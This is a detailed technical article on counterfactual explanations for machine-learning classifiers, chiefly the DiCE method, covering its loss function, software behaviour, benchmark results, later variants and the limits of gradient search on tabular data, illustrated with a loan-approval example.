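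No value of λ1 would produce the right figure. If λ1 is below 0.8, the lowest loss is at £60,000. Above 0.8, even the first extra £1,000 increases the loss, so the lowest loss is at the original application, which the lender refused. Both terms change at a constant rate, so the minimum jumps from one end to the other when λ1 passes 0.8.

The size of the overshoot depends on how steeply the model's output rises. If the same lender multiplied its score by ten, its decisions would stay the same, but a logit of 1 would correspond to an income of £37,500. A confident neural network may produce a much smaller overshoot than this model. Some margin is useful, since the later rounding steps can push a counterfactual back across the boundary. But an applicant told "£60,000" would reasonably but wrongly assume that £40,000 was too little.

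The same thing happens with a pair. The table shows the three parts of the loss for four possible pairs, again calculated by hand with λ1 = 0.5 and λ2 = 1. Each counterfactual is listed as income and debt in thousands of pounds, and the figures are rounded.

| Pair | Mean hinge loss | λ1 × mean distance | Diversity | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (35, 4) and (36, 4) | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
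| (60, 4) and (60, 4) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (35, 4) and (30, 2) | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| (60, 4) and (50, 0) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The diversity term works as intended, because the varied pairs have lower losses than the repetitive ones. But in the pair with the lowest loss, the applicant's options are to double her income, or to earn £50,000 and repay everything she owes. The third pair would be far more useful to her, but its loss is higher, mainly because both of its counterfactuals are exactly on the decision boundary.

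### From numbers back to an application

DiCE searches by gradient descent with Adam, the optimiser that Wachter and colleagues also used. It starts the counterfactuals at random points and updates all of them at every step. It stops when the loss has converged and the counterfactuals are valid, or after 5,000 steps. Mothilal and colleagues note that some counterfactuals may still be invalid by then, because the loss can have several local minima.

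Before searching, DiCE rescales every continuous feature to run from 0 to 1. Otherwise the same step would be trivial for an income in pounds but large for a number of credit cards. If the software also rescales the MADs, the £60,000 result stays the same.

Categorical features are harder to handle because gradient descent can't jump from "rent" to "mortgage". DiCE one-hot encodes them and lets each column take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. It adds a penalty when the columns for one feature don't sum to 1, but values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for rent, mortgage and outright ownership still satisfy that rule. At the end, DiCE picks the category with the largest value, here rent, and sets the others to zero. The model scored the mixture during the search, so this last step can change the decision.

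The paper's rule for the distance between categories doesn't quite fit this procedure either, because the distance is 1 if the category has changed and 0 otherwise, which gives the search no slope to follow. In InterpretML, the open-source project that hosts the DiCE software, the code for PyTorch models instead adds up the differences in each column. A complete switch from rent to mortgage then counts as 2, because one column falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1.

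### Undoing small changes

The loss has no term for sparsity, because the number of changed features takes only whole values and so is unsuitable for gradient descent. The search may therefore return an application in which nearly every number differs slightly from the original.

DiCE corrects this afterwards. In each counterfactual, it takes the continuous features that changed by less than a threshold and moves them back towards the applicant's real values, as far as it can without losing the desired decision. The threshold for each feature is the smaller of its MAD and the 10th percentile of people's distances from the median, ignoring people exactly at the median. Mothilal and colleagues chose the smaller figure because the MAD can be quite large for a feature that varies a lot.

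Suppose the threshold is £1,000 for both income and debt, and the search returns an income of £36,000 and a debt of £3,500. The debt has changed by only £500, so DiCE tries restoring it to £4,000. This lowers the score from 0.09 to 0.04, which is still an approval, so the applicant now has one thing to change instead of two. DiCE keeps the £6,000 change in her income because it is above the threshold, even though a change of £5,000 would have been enough. For the same reason, this step wouldn't correct the £60,000 income. It also doesn't restore categories.

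InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base* offers two ways to move a feature back toward its original value. The default takes small steps and tests the model after each one. The alternative repeatedly halves the gap, which is quicker for a feature with a wide range, such as income, but the instructions recommend it only if the model's prediction always moves in one direction as the feature rises.

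### What the user can rule out

People can limit the search by setting a range for a feature, such as an income of no more than $200,000, or by listing the features that may change. After every step, the PyTorch code moves any value outside its range back to the nearest limit. It keeps features that are not on the list fixed by setting their gradients to zero.

A user can also weight each feature by how hard it is to change. Otherwise DiCE divides by the MAD, which can be a poor guide to difficulty. InterpretML's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* gives the default weights for census data used to predict whether someone has a high income. Under these weights, changing a person's age counts as about seven times as hard as changing a category such as education, and changing weekly working hours counts as about three times as hard as changing age. The guide acknowledges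 that this sounds odd, since nobody can change their age. The weights only reflect that people in the data differ more in age than in hours.

Giving both features a weight of 1 makes the counterfactuals worse. In the guide's example, age and working hours then moved to the limits of their permitted ranges (17 to 90 years and 1 to 99 hours) in most of the counterfactuals. This happens because, with the encoding used, moving a rescaled feature across its entire range adds at most 1 to the summed distance, while switching a single category adds 2. Changing someone's age to 90 therefore adds less to the distance than changing their occupation.

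Ranges also can't capture how features depend on one another. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* points out that a 22-year-old can't become 20, even though 20 is a possible age in general. A user could rule this out by setting the lower limit to 22 for that person, but she couldn't use ranges to state that a new degree takes time and so requires a higher age. Mothilal and colleagues wait until the search has finished, then discard counterfactuals that break such rules. They acknowledge that building the rules into the search would be more efficient, since filtering can leave the user with fewer options than she asked for.

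### The software today

The name DiCE now refers to a research project and a software package as well as the method in the paper. Microsoft, where two of the paper's three authors worked, has ended the research project and labels its *DiCE* pages an archive. The software has outlasted the project, with version 0.12 released in July 2025, according to piwheels' *dice-ml*.

DiCE changed most in 2021, when it added support for models built with scikit-learn, a popular toolkit for tabular data, according to InterpretML's *Releases*. Many of these models, such as random forests, have no useful gradients, so the release added three search methods that need only the model's output: random sampling, a genetic algorithm, and a lookup of similar cases in the training data. It also extended DiCE to models that choose among more than two classes or predict a number.

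Random sampling is now the default in the code published by InterpretML, even for neural networks, and a developer has to request the gradient-based search. According to InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_random*, the random search makes random edits to copies of the application, keeps the edited copies that receive the desired decision, and picks the requested number of them at random. It then applies the sparsity step. It never computes a distance to the original or a determinant, so by default the loss and the diversity score described above don't affect the result.

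The *Quick introduction* gives an example. A random forest predicts a low income for a 29-year-old married woman who has a high-school education and does manual work for a private employer. The search returns two counterfactuals under the heading "Diverse Counterfactual set". Both require her to work for the government. In one she is also single, and in the other she also has an associate degree. A determinant would have allowed this overlap but given a higher score to a pair without it.

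The documentation doesn't fully reflect the new default, random sampling. InterpretML's *dice_ml.explainer_interfaces package* states that random sampling ignores the weights for proximity and diversity. Yet the software's main page, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan's *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE) for ML*, shows how to set up DiCE without naming a method and then how to adjust those two weights. Anyone who follows these instructions will get counterfactuals, but the weights will have no effect on them.

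Even with the gradient-based search, the user's weights may have no effect. The published code has a general routine that accepts both weights but does not pass them on, and the PyTorch search appears to rely on it. If so, that search uses weights of 0.5 and 1 whatever the user enters. The version for TensorFlow, another toolkit for neural networks, has its own routine that takes the weights directly.

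The PyTorch search also departs from the paper in several details:

| | 2020 paper | PyTorch code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Random | The person's own data, with each further counterfactual shifted by another 0.01 |
| Distance in the diversity score | Averaged over features | Summed over columns |
| Addition to the diagonal of K | Small random amounts | 0.0001 |
| Penalty if a category's columns don't sum to 1 | "High" | Weight of 0.1 |
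| Number of steps | At most 5,000 | At least 500, at most 5,000 |

The small shift in the starting points is necessary because counterfactuals that all began at the same point would have the same slopes at every step and would never separate.

Summing the distances raises the diversity score. In the loan example, the pair that scored 0.67 would score 0.84, and the near-duplicates would score 0.17 instead of 0.09. The effect grows with the number of columns, because two counterfactuals that differ slightly in each of fifty columns can have a large total distance. The score then approaches its maximum of 1 sooner, and the search gains little from separating them further.

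The code also has a fallback in case the final set contains an invalid counterfactual. After every step, it rounds a copy of the current counterfactuals and checks whether the model gives all of them the desired decision. Among the sets that pass, it saves the one whose predictions lie closest to the threshold. If the final set fails, the code returns the saved set, if there is one. The applicant may then receive better advice, because the saved counterfactuals overshoot the threshold by less than minimizing the hinge loss would require.

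In the *Quick introduction*, the gradient-based search produces a more varied set than the random search, although for a different person and a different model. A neural network predicts a high income for a 50-year-old married man, and the search looks for four ways to reverse that prediction. The first makes him 23 with a 13-hour working week, the second makes him 17 and changes his race, the third leaves him single with only a school education, and the fourth makes him a divorced 62-year-old manual worker. The four are clearly different and may be informative about the model, but hardly any of them describes something that could happen to him. The TensorFlow version took 94 seconds to find them, while the random search took less than a second to find its two.

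### Getting other answers out of the same search

The software can also rank features by generating at least ten counterfactuals for a person and counting how often each feature changes. For the 29-year-old woman, employer and education each changed in 60 per cent of the counterfactuals, occupation in 50 per cent and gender in 20 per cent. Under random sampling, these shares partly depend on which features the search happened to edit, so a small difference between two features may mean nothing.

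The *Quick introduction* also suggests a more direct test of whether a feature was necessary or sufficient for a decision. The user tests necessity by letting only that feature vary. If a counterfactual turns up, the decision depended on that feature. She tests sufficiency by freezing the feature and letting everything else vary. If no counterfactual exists, the feature alone was enough to fix the outcome.

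A single counterfactual settles the necessity test. The sufficiency test is weaker, because DiCE can miss a counterfactual that exists.

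## How well do DiCE and later diversity methods perform?

When Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE's gradient-based search in 2020, it nearly always found as many distinct, valid counterfactuals as they requested. These were more varied than those from simpler searches, but further from the person's own data. The search did worse in a later test on hospital records with many more features.

### The 2020 experiments

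Mothilal and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of four public datasets, with a single hidden layer of 20 units (5 for LendingClub).

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Features (continuous) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | 8 (2) | 82% |
| LendingClub | Whether a borrower will repay | 8 (4) | 66% |
| German Credit | Whether an applicant is a good credit risk | 20 (5) | 77% |
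| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend within two years | 5 (1) | 67% |

They report averages over 500 random cases from each test set. But they say they set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves 200 people in German Credit and about 360 in COMPAS, so the 500 cases from each of these two datasets can't all be different people.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan compared DiCE with a search restarted from random points and with a version of DiCE that had no diversity term. For validity, they divided the number of distinct, valid counterfactuals by the number requested. For diversity, they averaged the distance between every pair of counterfactuals, treating continuous and categorical features separately. They avoided the determinant so that they would not score DiCE on the quantity it optimises. The average distance is still related to the determinant, because both rise as counterfactuals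 move apart.

DiCE's validity was close to 100 per cent on all four datasets, even with ten counterfactuals per person. On COMPAS, neither of the simpler searches found more than six counterfactuals for anyone. DiCE increased diversity most on LendingClub, where its ten counterfactuals were up to eleven times as far apart in their continuous features as those from the simpler searches.

DiCE's counterfactuals were also further from the original data. For categorical features, the loss of proximity was small, at most about 30 per cent. For continuous features, the step that undoes small changes recovered some of the lost proximity, but the counterfactuals then differed from one another in fewer features.

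### Against Russell's exact search

Russell's integer program works only for linear models, so Mothilal and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each dataset for this comparison. DiCE again reached 100 per cent validity. Russell's method fell further behind as they requested more counterfactuals, and never returned more than four on COMPAS.

Russell's method stops when its bans leave nothing new to find, and the validity score counts every missing counterfactual as a failure. If ten counterfactuals are requested and the method returns only four, all correct, it scores 40 per cent, so this gap does not mean that its answers were wrong.

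DiCE's sets were more diverse than Russell's on every dataset, and on Adult and LendingClub they were also closer to the original data and changed fewer features. Russell's first answer is the closest counterfactual that exists, but his later answers have to avoid earlier changes and can become unwieldy. The comparison includes only people for whom his program returned all k answers, so at high values of k the averages contain many of these later ones. An applicant who reads only the first two or three answers might well prefer Russell's.

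### A stand-in for human understanding

Mothilal and colleagues also used a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier as a stand-in for people, to estimate whether counterfactuals help them predict what the model will do in similar cases. This classifier gives a new case the same label as the most similar example in its training data, which here contained only the person's original data and the counterfactuals. They drew 1,000 random cases from around the original and checked how often the classifier's labels matched the model's decisions.

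They compared it with LIME's local approximation. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of cases assigned to the desired class that really belonged there with the share of cases belonging there that the classifier found. A perfect score is 1. On Adult, with four counterfactuals and the smallest neighbourhood (0.5 MADs), DiCE scored 0.44 and LIME, which had used 5,000 sampled cases to build its approximation, scored 0.19. DiCE also scored higher in most other settings, but not on LendingClub with ten counterfactuals and the same neighbourhood.

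The result provides little evidence about the value of diversity, because restarts and the version without a diversity term usually scored about as well as DiCE. Two counterfactuals seemed to provide most of the benefit.

Nearest-neighbour scoring can also favour the wrong counterfactuals. In the two-feature loan model, an applicant with £4,000 of debt is refused at an income of £30,000 and approved from £35,000. A classifier given only those two incomes predicts approval above £32,500, the halfway point, and is wrong from there up to £35,000. If the counterfactual were £40,000, the halfway point would fall exactly on the decision boundary, so that counterfactual would score better even though it overstates the income the applicant needs.

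The neighbourhoods are not very local either. The limit of 0.5 MADs applies only to continuous features, while categorical features take random values. A test case "near" a 22-year-old service worker in the Adult data could have any occupation, marital status or race. On COMPAS, four of the five features are categorical and vary freely.

Mothilal and colleagues evaluated DiCE without human participants. They call a behavioural study the gold standard but left it for future work, along with the question of whether too many options would make choosing harder.

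### Hospital triage

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Mothilal, Tan, Sharma and Divyat Mahajan tried DiCE on a more demanding problem, predicting at triage whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. The model uses 222 features, 200 of which record whether the patient has a particular complaint. Its network has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, making it larger than those in the first tests. They requested between one and eight counterfactuals for each of 200 patients.

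| Counterfactuals requested (k) | Average share that were distinct and valid | Patients who received a full set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 198 |
| 2 | 92% | 187 |
| 4 | 86% | 134 |
| 6 | 72% | 65 |
| 8 | 68% | 53 |

When eight counterfactuals were requested, patients received between five and six usable ones on average, and only about a quarter received all eight. On Adult, German Credit and LendingClub, the same procedure gave between 96 and 100 per cent for every number requested.

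Mothilal and Tan conclude that diverse counterfactuals are harder to find in the hospital data. The experiment doesn't show why, because the number of features, the share of yes-or-no features and the size of the network all changed at once. It also left out random restarts, so it is unclear whether the diversity term helped or hurt.

Lowering DiCE's diversity weight from 1 to 0.5 or 0.25 barely affected how often it changed each feature, with correlations above 0.96 between the frequencies at different settings. Adjusting the weight may therefore do little for a user who wants counterfactuals that change different features.

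### DiCE-Extended

Researchers have since proposed many alternatives to DiCE, but the published comparisons are hard to interpret. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) says there are no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals beyond checking validity, and that papers introducing a method generally show it outperforming others on selected metrics. Furman and colleagues, who built the CEL benchmark, note that an apparent improvement may come from a different model or data encoding. CEL removes those differences, but it compares methods on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility, not diversity.

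Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz (2025), in *DiCE-Extended*, wanted counterfactuals that remain stable under small changes. This matters to an applicant who aims to earn £35,000 and ends up earning £34,900. They added a fourth term to DiCE's loss that compares each counterfactual with a copy containing a little random noise. The program converts both to rows of zeros and ones and computes their Dice–Sørensen coefficient (unrelated to DiCE), which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size and equals 1 for identical rows.

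This term measures whether the noisy copy looks like the original counterfactual, not whether the model would still approve it. A small change in income may not alter the zeros and ones. When Bakir and colleagues tried weights between 0 and 1 for the new term, the computed robustness varied by only about 0.0003. They chose 0.4, and none of their tables compares the robustness of the two methods.

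They do compare validity, on the same four datasets as in 2020 and with three kinds of software:

| Dataset | Scikit-learn: DiCE → Extended | PyTorch: DiCE → Extended | TensorFlow: DiCE → Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.77 → 0.89 | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| COMPAS | 0.49 → 0.66 | 0.18 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.90 |
| German Credit | 0.70 → 0.45 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.58 → 0.99 |
| LendingClub | 0.67 → 0.77 | 0.48 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.87 |

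Validity rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. But DiCE's validity in these comparisons is far below the nearly 100 per cent of the original tests, and the paper gives no formula for validity. According to another column, the scikit-learn models classified all of DiCE's counterfactuals correctly, yet the validity of those counterfactuals was only 0.49 to 0.77. The new loss also assumes a differentiable model, but those four models are random forests, which aren't differentiable. The improvement may be real, but the tables don't establish that the robustness term caused it.

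### DiCoFlex

DiCE starts a new search for every person. *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second model once and uses it to generate counterfactuals for anyone. This model is a conditional normalizing flow, a neural network that turns random noise into rows of data through a series of reversible steps. It is "conditional" because the rows also depend on the person's data and the desired decision.

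To train the flow, the researchers take a person from the dataset and find the most similar people whom the classifier places in the desired class. Given the first person's data, the flow learns to assign high probability to rows like those of the similar people. Different draws of noise produce different counterfactuals, without a diversity term or access to the classifier's gradients.

The user can also adjust how the flow measures similarity by setting p, the power to which it raises each feature difference between two people before adding them up. With p at 2, large differences dominate the sum, as in ordinary straight-line distance. With p at 0.01, a difference of 5 becomes about 1.02 and a difference of 0.1 becomes about 0.98, so the sum nearly equals the number of features that differ. A low p therefore favours counterfactuals that change few features.

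DiCoFlex's clearest gain over DiCE is speed. Generating one counterfactual for each of 100 people took DiCoFlex about 0.12 seconds, excluding training, and DiCE more than 1,000 seconds. DiCoFlex also changed continuous features less on all five datasets, by factors of about two to ten, but it often changed more categorical features. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, it changed half of each person's categorical features, compared with about a tenth for DiCE.

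Both methods had perfect validity, but only because the researchers generated up to 100 counterfactuals per person and randomly picked ten of the valid ones. DiCoFlex had the higher diversity score on every dataset, for example 13.1 against 8.3 on LendingClub. The score is the logarithm of a "hypervolume", which the researchers describe as spread and coverage in "objective space". They don't name the objectives, so it is hard to say what the difference would mean to an applicant.

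DiCoFlex's counterfactuals also tend to lie well past the decision boundary. On average, the classifier gave them a probability of at least 0.97 of belonging to the desired class, which the paper presents as a strength. This is only partly useful to a refused applicant, who learns what a safely approved customer looks like but not the smallest change that would have been enough for approval.

Users can ask DiCoFlex to keep certain features fixed, which makes those features much less likely to change but doesn't guarantee that they won't. On the Adult dataset, such a request reduced the share of counterfactuals with a notable change in age from 83 to 7 per cent, and the share that changed race from 17 to 5 per cent. A lender would still have to filter out the counterfactuals that change these features.

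### Counterfactuals in the user's own terms

Some differences between counterfactuals are too small to mean anything to the person reading them. Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, ask the user to describe each numerical feature in words such as "low", "medium" and "high", which serve as the "expert knowledge" of the title. Their variant, DiCE_f, then measures changes on a scale built from these words.

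With three terms, clearly low values become 0, clearly medium values 0.5 and clearly high values 1. Values between two terms get a number in between, so one that is half low and half medium becomes 0.25. If an applicant regards all incomes from £28,000 to £36,000 as medium, a rise from £30,000 to £35,000 leaves the number at 0.5.

Bensalem and colleagues tested DiCE_f on American flights from 2008, with a model that predicts delays of more than 15 minutes. They requested five counterfactuals for each of several thousand flights and called a counterfactual fully perceptible if every change in it altered the description in words. All of DiCE_f's counterfactuals met this standard by design, but only 30.8 per cent of DiCE's did. Training the prediction model on the verbal scale raised DiCE's share to 49.5 per cent.

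They also report a median diversity of 7.58 for DiCE_f and 2.83 for DiCE, but they measured it on the verbal scale that only DiCE_f uses in its search. The model was XGBoost, a collection of decision trees, so they presumably ran one of DiCE's gradient-free searches. If they used the default, random sampling, DiCE was not optimizing for diversity.

The researchers chose a common-sense vocabulary for the test, and a study with real users is still under way. The approach makes most sense when the explanation is in words, because a reader could then miss a change that the decision depends on. An applicant who receives exact figures can see a rise from £30,000 to £35,000, and may need the exact amount to plan.

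### What a diversity score leaves out

In their review, Laugel and colleagues distinguish three meanings of diversity. Counterfactuals can differ in the criteria they satisfy (one may be closer and another more plausible), in their feature values, or in the actions they require of the person. They place DiCE and 23 of the other 32 methods they list under feature values, but argue that this kind of diversity doesn't meet any need users have expressed and is at best a proxy for a choice of actions. They make an exception for developers, who may want to explore the decision boundary while debugging a model.

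In the loan example, a more diverse score can go with less choice for the applicant. Suppose one explanation offers a real choice between an income of £35,000 and a debt of £2,000, while another offers only two incomes, £35,000 and £60,000. DiCE's determinant is 0.67 for the first pair and 0.80 for the second, because a £25,000 difference in income counts as a large distance. The average distance between counterfactuals is also larger for the second pair. Counting the features that differ would correctly rank the first pair higher, and Mothilal and colleagues reported such a count alongside their distances.

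But even a count can miss a change that all the counterfactuals share. In one of the LendingClub examples from 2020, the model predicted that a borrower with an income of about $70,000 would default. DiCE returned four counterfactuals with incomes from about $61,000 to $131,000. One also changed the borrower's state from New York to Texas, and another added 14 years of credit history. All four raised the loan grade from D to A or B. LendingClub assigns that grade itself, so a borrower who can't get it changed can't use any of the four counterfactuals.

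The determinant also becomes less informative as counterfactuals move apart. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) evaluates the diversity of DiCE's counterfactuals on four datasets. The average distance between counterfactuals is 21.7 on one dataset and 38.6 on another, but the determinant is nearly the same, at 0.976 and 0.979.

Laugel and colleagues propose that people should be able to see how their options differ. Counterfactuals that suggest different actions are therefore useful, because an applicant can tell a higher income from a smaller debt. Differences in plausibility are less useful, because she can't see from two altered applications which one resembles more real customers. Laugel and colleagues also warn that with many methods, including DiCE, asking for more counterfactuals eventually produces redundant ones.

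Some evidence suggests that several explanations are better than one. Laugel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Clara Bove and others in which people who received several counterfactuals understood a classifier's decisions better and were more satisfied. Their own review compares definitions of diversity without testing how people react to them, and they left for future studies the question of which kind of diversity helps users most.

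## Why does gradient search struggle on tabular data?

Wachter and colleagues' method and the original version of DiCE both change an application step by step, following the gradient of a loss function. This works best when every input is a number that can vary smoothly and the model's score varies smoothly with it. Images come close to meeting these conditions, since any pixel can become slightly brighter. Tables of loan applicants often don't meet them, because they mix incomes with occupations, some of their columns are mostly zeros, and the model that scores them is often a collection of decision trees.

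### Models without slopes

A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether their income is at least £35,000, and gives everyone in the same final group the same score. Raising an income from £30,000 to £30,001 has no effect on the score unless a threshold lies between them. The slope is therefore zero except at thresholds, where the score jumps and the slope is undefined. A random forest averages many trees, so its steps are smaller and more numerous, but they are still flat.

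Suppose a random forest refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and would approve her from £35,000. The prediction term in the loss has a slope of zero, so it gives the search no direction, however large its weight λ is. Only the distance term has a slope, and it leads back to her real income. A search that starts from her own data therefore never moves. If the search starts from £45,000, which the forest would approve, it moves down past £35,000 because nothing in the gradient marks the threshold. It ends at £30,000, with a "counterfactual" identical to the original application.

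A neural network can have the same problem if the lender's software processes the data first. If the software sorts incomes into bands, a rise within a band doesn't change what the network receives. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISCOVER* that such banding, thresholds and hand-written rules can remove the slopes from an otherwise smooth system. They also describe tree-based methods as strong baselines for tabular data, especially with mixed features and missing values, so the problem is common. They study how to change the data of a whole group of people to shift the group's predictions. In their main comparison, an earlier gradient-based solver for this task has no results for random forests and two other kinds of tree ensemble.

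Some programs, such as Seldon's, can estimate a slope by changing a feature and running the model again. But a trial change of £1 would still have no effect here. A trial change of £5,000 would show that £35,000 is enough, but in general a large change shows only that a threshold lies somewhere in that range. A lender could also train a smooth model to approximate the forest and search that instead, as long as it checks the result on the forest.

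Published DiCE results on tree models therefore can't come from the 2020 gradient-based search. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026), which compares methods on random forests, describes its version of DiCE as gradient-free and sampling-based.

### Confident refusals

Even a smooth model can be almost flat where it is confident. A classifier usually converts its logit into a probability p along an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p).

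If we treat the score in the two-feature loan model as a logit, the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £4,000 has a logit of −0.2 and a probability of 0.45, so the steepness is about 0.25. An applicant with the same income and a debt of £82,000 has a logit of −8. Her probability and the steepness are both about 0.0003, so the steepness is more than 700 times smaller than for the first applicant.

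This matters if the search measures the squared gap between the probability and a target of 0.5, and weights distance by the MAD as before. A higher income then lowers the total loss only if λ exceeds about 100 for the first applicant and about 7,500 for the second. Below that threshold, a search that starts from the applicant's own data doesn't move. Raising λ in stages eventually gets it moving, but a program that limits λ or the number of steps may stop before it finds a counterfactual for the people furthest from approval.

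Rounding can make this worse when someone wants to know what would have turned a confident approval into a refusal. In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. The computed slope is then zero, so changing λ does not help.

DiCE largely avoids this problem because its hinge loss uses the logit instead of the probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit stays the same until the logit reaches 1, so the loss pushes both applicants equally strongly. The drawback is the overshoot described earlier. The hinge loss also can't restore slopes that disappear inside the network. A common type of network unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If a feature affects an applicant's score only through units that are inactive in this way, the slope for that feature is zero.

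### Categories that break on rounding

Gradient-based methods usually let the one-hot columns of a categorical feature take fractional values during the search. Suppose an applicant is in category A, which contributes −1 to the score, while category B would contribute +2, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least zero. A mixture of 0.6 A and 0.4 B scores −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, which is enough for approval. But if the software then rounds to the larger share, the applicant is back in A with a score of −1, and the lender refuses. The law-school experiment produced fractional values for race for the same reason.

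Rounding after every step prevents such mixtures but can stop categories from changing at all. Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024), in *TABCF*, followed a feature with seven categories through DiCE's search. In a simplified version with two categories, A and B, the applicant starts in A, so the columns are 1 and 0. A step towards B might change them to 1 and 0.1. These sum to 1.1, which triggers DiCE's penalty for columns that don't sum to 1. The software then keeps the category with the larger value, which is still A, and resets B to 0. The next step starts from the same place, so the category can change only if a single step takes B past A.

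According to Panagiotou and colleagues, all the implementations they compared with their own method round after each step. Mothilal and colleagues described rounding only at the end of DiCE's search, so the finding applies more to the tested software than to the published method. Rounding only at the end can produce invalid counterfactuals, while rounding after each step can stop categorical features from changing.

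A partial remedy, the Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to the shares and then sharpens them:

new share of category i = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / sum over all categories j of exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here πᵢ is the current share, gᵢ is the noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. Without noise, a temperature of 1 leaves shares of 0.6 and 0.4 unchanged, while a temperature of 0.1 turns them into about 0.98 and 0.02. With noise, B gets the larger share in 40 per cent of draws, so the search regularly tries it.

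Panagiotou and colleagues give the classifier the rounded category and use the unrounded shares only to calculate slopes, so the classifier never scores a mixture. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025) do the same in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* for a similar reason. They note that Wachter and colleagues' search treats every feature as continuous, so it doesn't directly apply to categories. The slopes are still approximate, because they describe a gradual shift from A to B when the real change is a jump. Lowering the temperature brings the shares closer to real categories but makes most of the slopes very small, as with a confident classifier.

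### Columns that are mostly zero

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero for any feature on which more than half the people share a value, as when five people have savings of £0, £0, £0, £5,000 and £20,000. When the distance function divides by the MAD, any change in savings has an infinite distance. Leaving savings unchanged gives 0/0, which a computer records as "not a number", and that result can spread through the rest of the calculation. Depending on the software, the search may fail or never suggest a change in savings.

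Mothilal and colleagues adopted the same distance for DiCE and gave no rule for a MAD of zero. If a programmer replaced the zero with 1, savings would go from being impossible to change to being one of the easiest features to change. On DiCE's scale of 0 to 1, a move from no savings to the highest savings in the data would add only 1 to the summed distance. If incomes run from £0 to £200,000 with a MAD of £10,000, a move across the whole income range would add 20.

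If the MAD remains zero, the threshold for DiCE's later sparsity step is zero too, so DiCE would never undo a small change in savings.

Using the standard deviation of the five values, about £7,700, avoids the division by zero, but a single very rich customer can inflate it. A lender could also set the scale by hand, which at least makes the choice visible.

### Small changes that never disappear

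For a model that is a weighted sum, changing only one feature normally gives the smallest L1 distance. Gradient-based search often changes many features anyway, because it rarely brings a change back to exactly zero. The slope of the L1 distance stays the same size as a change shrinks, then reverses direction when the change passes zero.

Suppose the search has moved an applicant's debt £300 above its real value and now moves it back by £200 at a time. The difference goes from £300 to £100, then to −£100, then back to £100. Smaller steps would leave a smaller difference, but it still wouldn't be zero. Adam's early steps can also be large. Mothilal and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05, at which a typical early step is about 5 per cent of a feature's range. For incomes from £0 to £200,000, a step of that size is £10,000.

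In *CARLA*, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) measured how many of the changes in each counterfactual were unnecessary. They restored each changed feature to its original value, one at a time, and counted how often the decision stayed favourable. Their benchmark covers 11 methods, three datasets and two models, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three hidden layers. It reduces each categorical feature to its most common value and "other", because several methods could handle only two categories per feature. The table shows the results for Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE on the Adult census data and on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting financial distress.

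| Data and model | Method | Success rate | Unnecessary changes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | Wachter | 50% | 4.45 | 15.72 |
| | DiCE | 100% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Adult, logistic regression | Wachter | 100% | 1.67 | 0.03 |
| | DiCE | 100% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Give Me Some Credit, neural network | Wachter | 100% | 6.56 | 0.02 |
| | DiCE | 100% | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | Wachter | 100% | 6.12 | 0.01 |
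| | DiCE | 100% | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The last pair of rows is the most informative about Wachter and colleagues' method. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum, and the method measured distance with the L1 norm, so the closest counterfactual should usually change only one feature. On average, the search made about six unnecessary changes in a dataset with 11 features. The distance function can't be the cause, so the problem must be in the search. It may have stopped as soon as the decision changed, before the distance term could undo the unnecessary changes.

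DiCE did much better, but it's unclear whether gradient search was the reason. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe DiCE as gradient descent, yet 0.13 seconds is very fast for a search that takes hundreds of steps. The DiCE package also offers random sampling, which tends to change few features, and the benchmark may have used that instead.

DiCE undoes small changes after the search. Another standard technique for L1 problems shrinks each change by a fixed amount after every step of the search and sets any change smaller than that amount to exactly zero.

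### Different starts, different answers

Suppose a neural network approves loans of up to £10,000 and, because large borrowers in the training data repaid well, also loans of £17,000 or more. Its score is lowest at £11,500. An applicant asks for £12,000 and the lender refuses her. From £12,000 the score rises as the loan gets larger, so a search that starts from her own data moves upwards and, once λ is large enough, ends at £17,000. If the search starts from £11,000, it ends at £10,000. A program that always starts from the person's own data would therefore recommend borrowing £5,000 more, although borrowing £2,000 less would be enough.

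Random restarts make the search more likely to find the closer counterfactual, but nobody knows in advance how many starts it needs. The search can also end in a local minimum where the decision is still a refusal. Unlike Ustun and colleagues' solver, gradient search can't show that no counterfactual exists.

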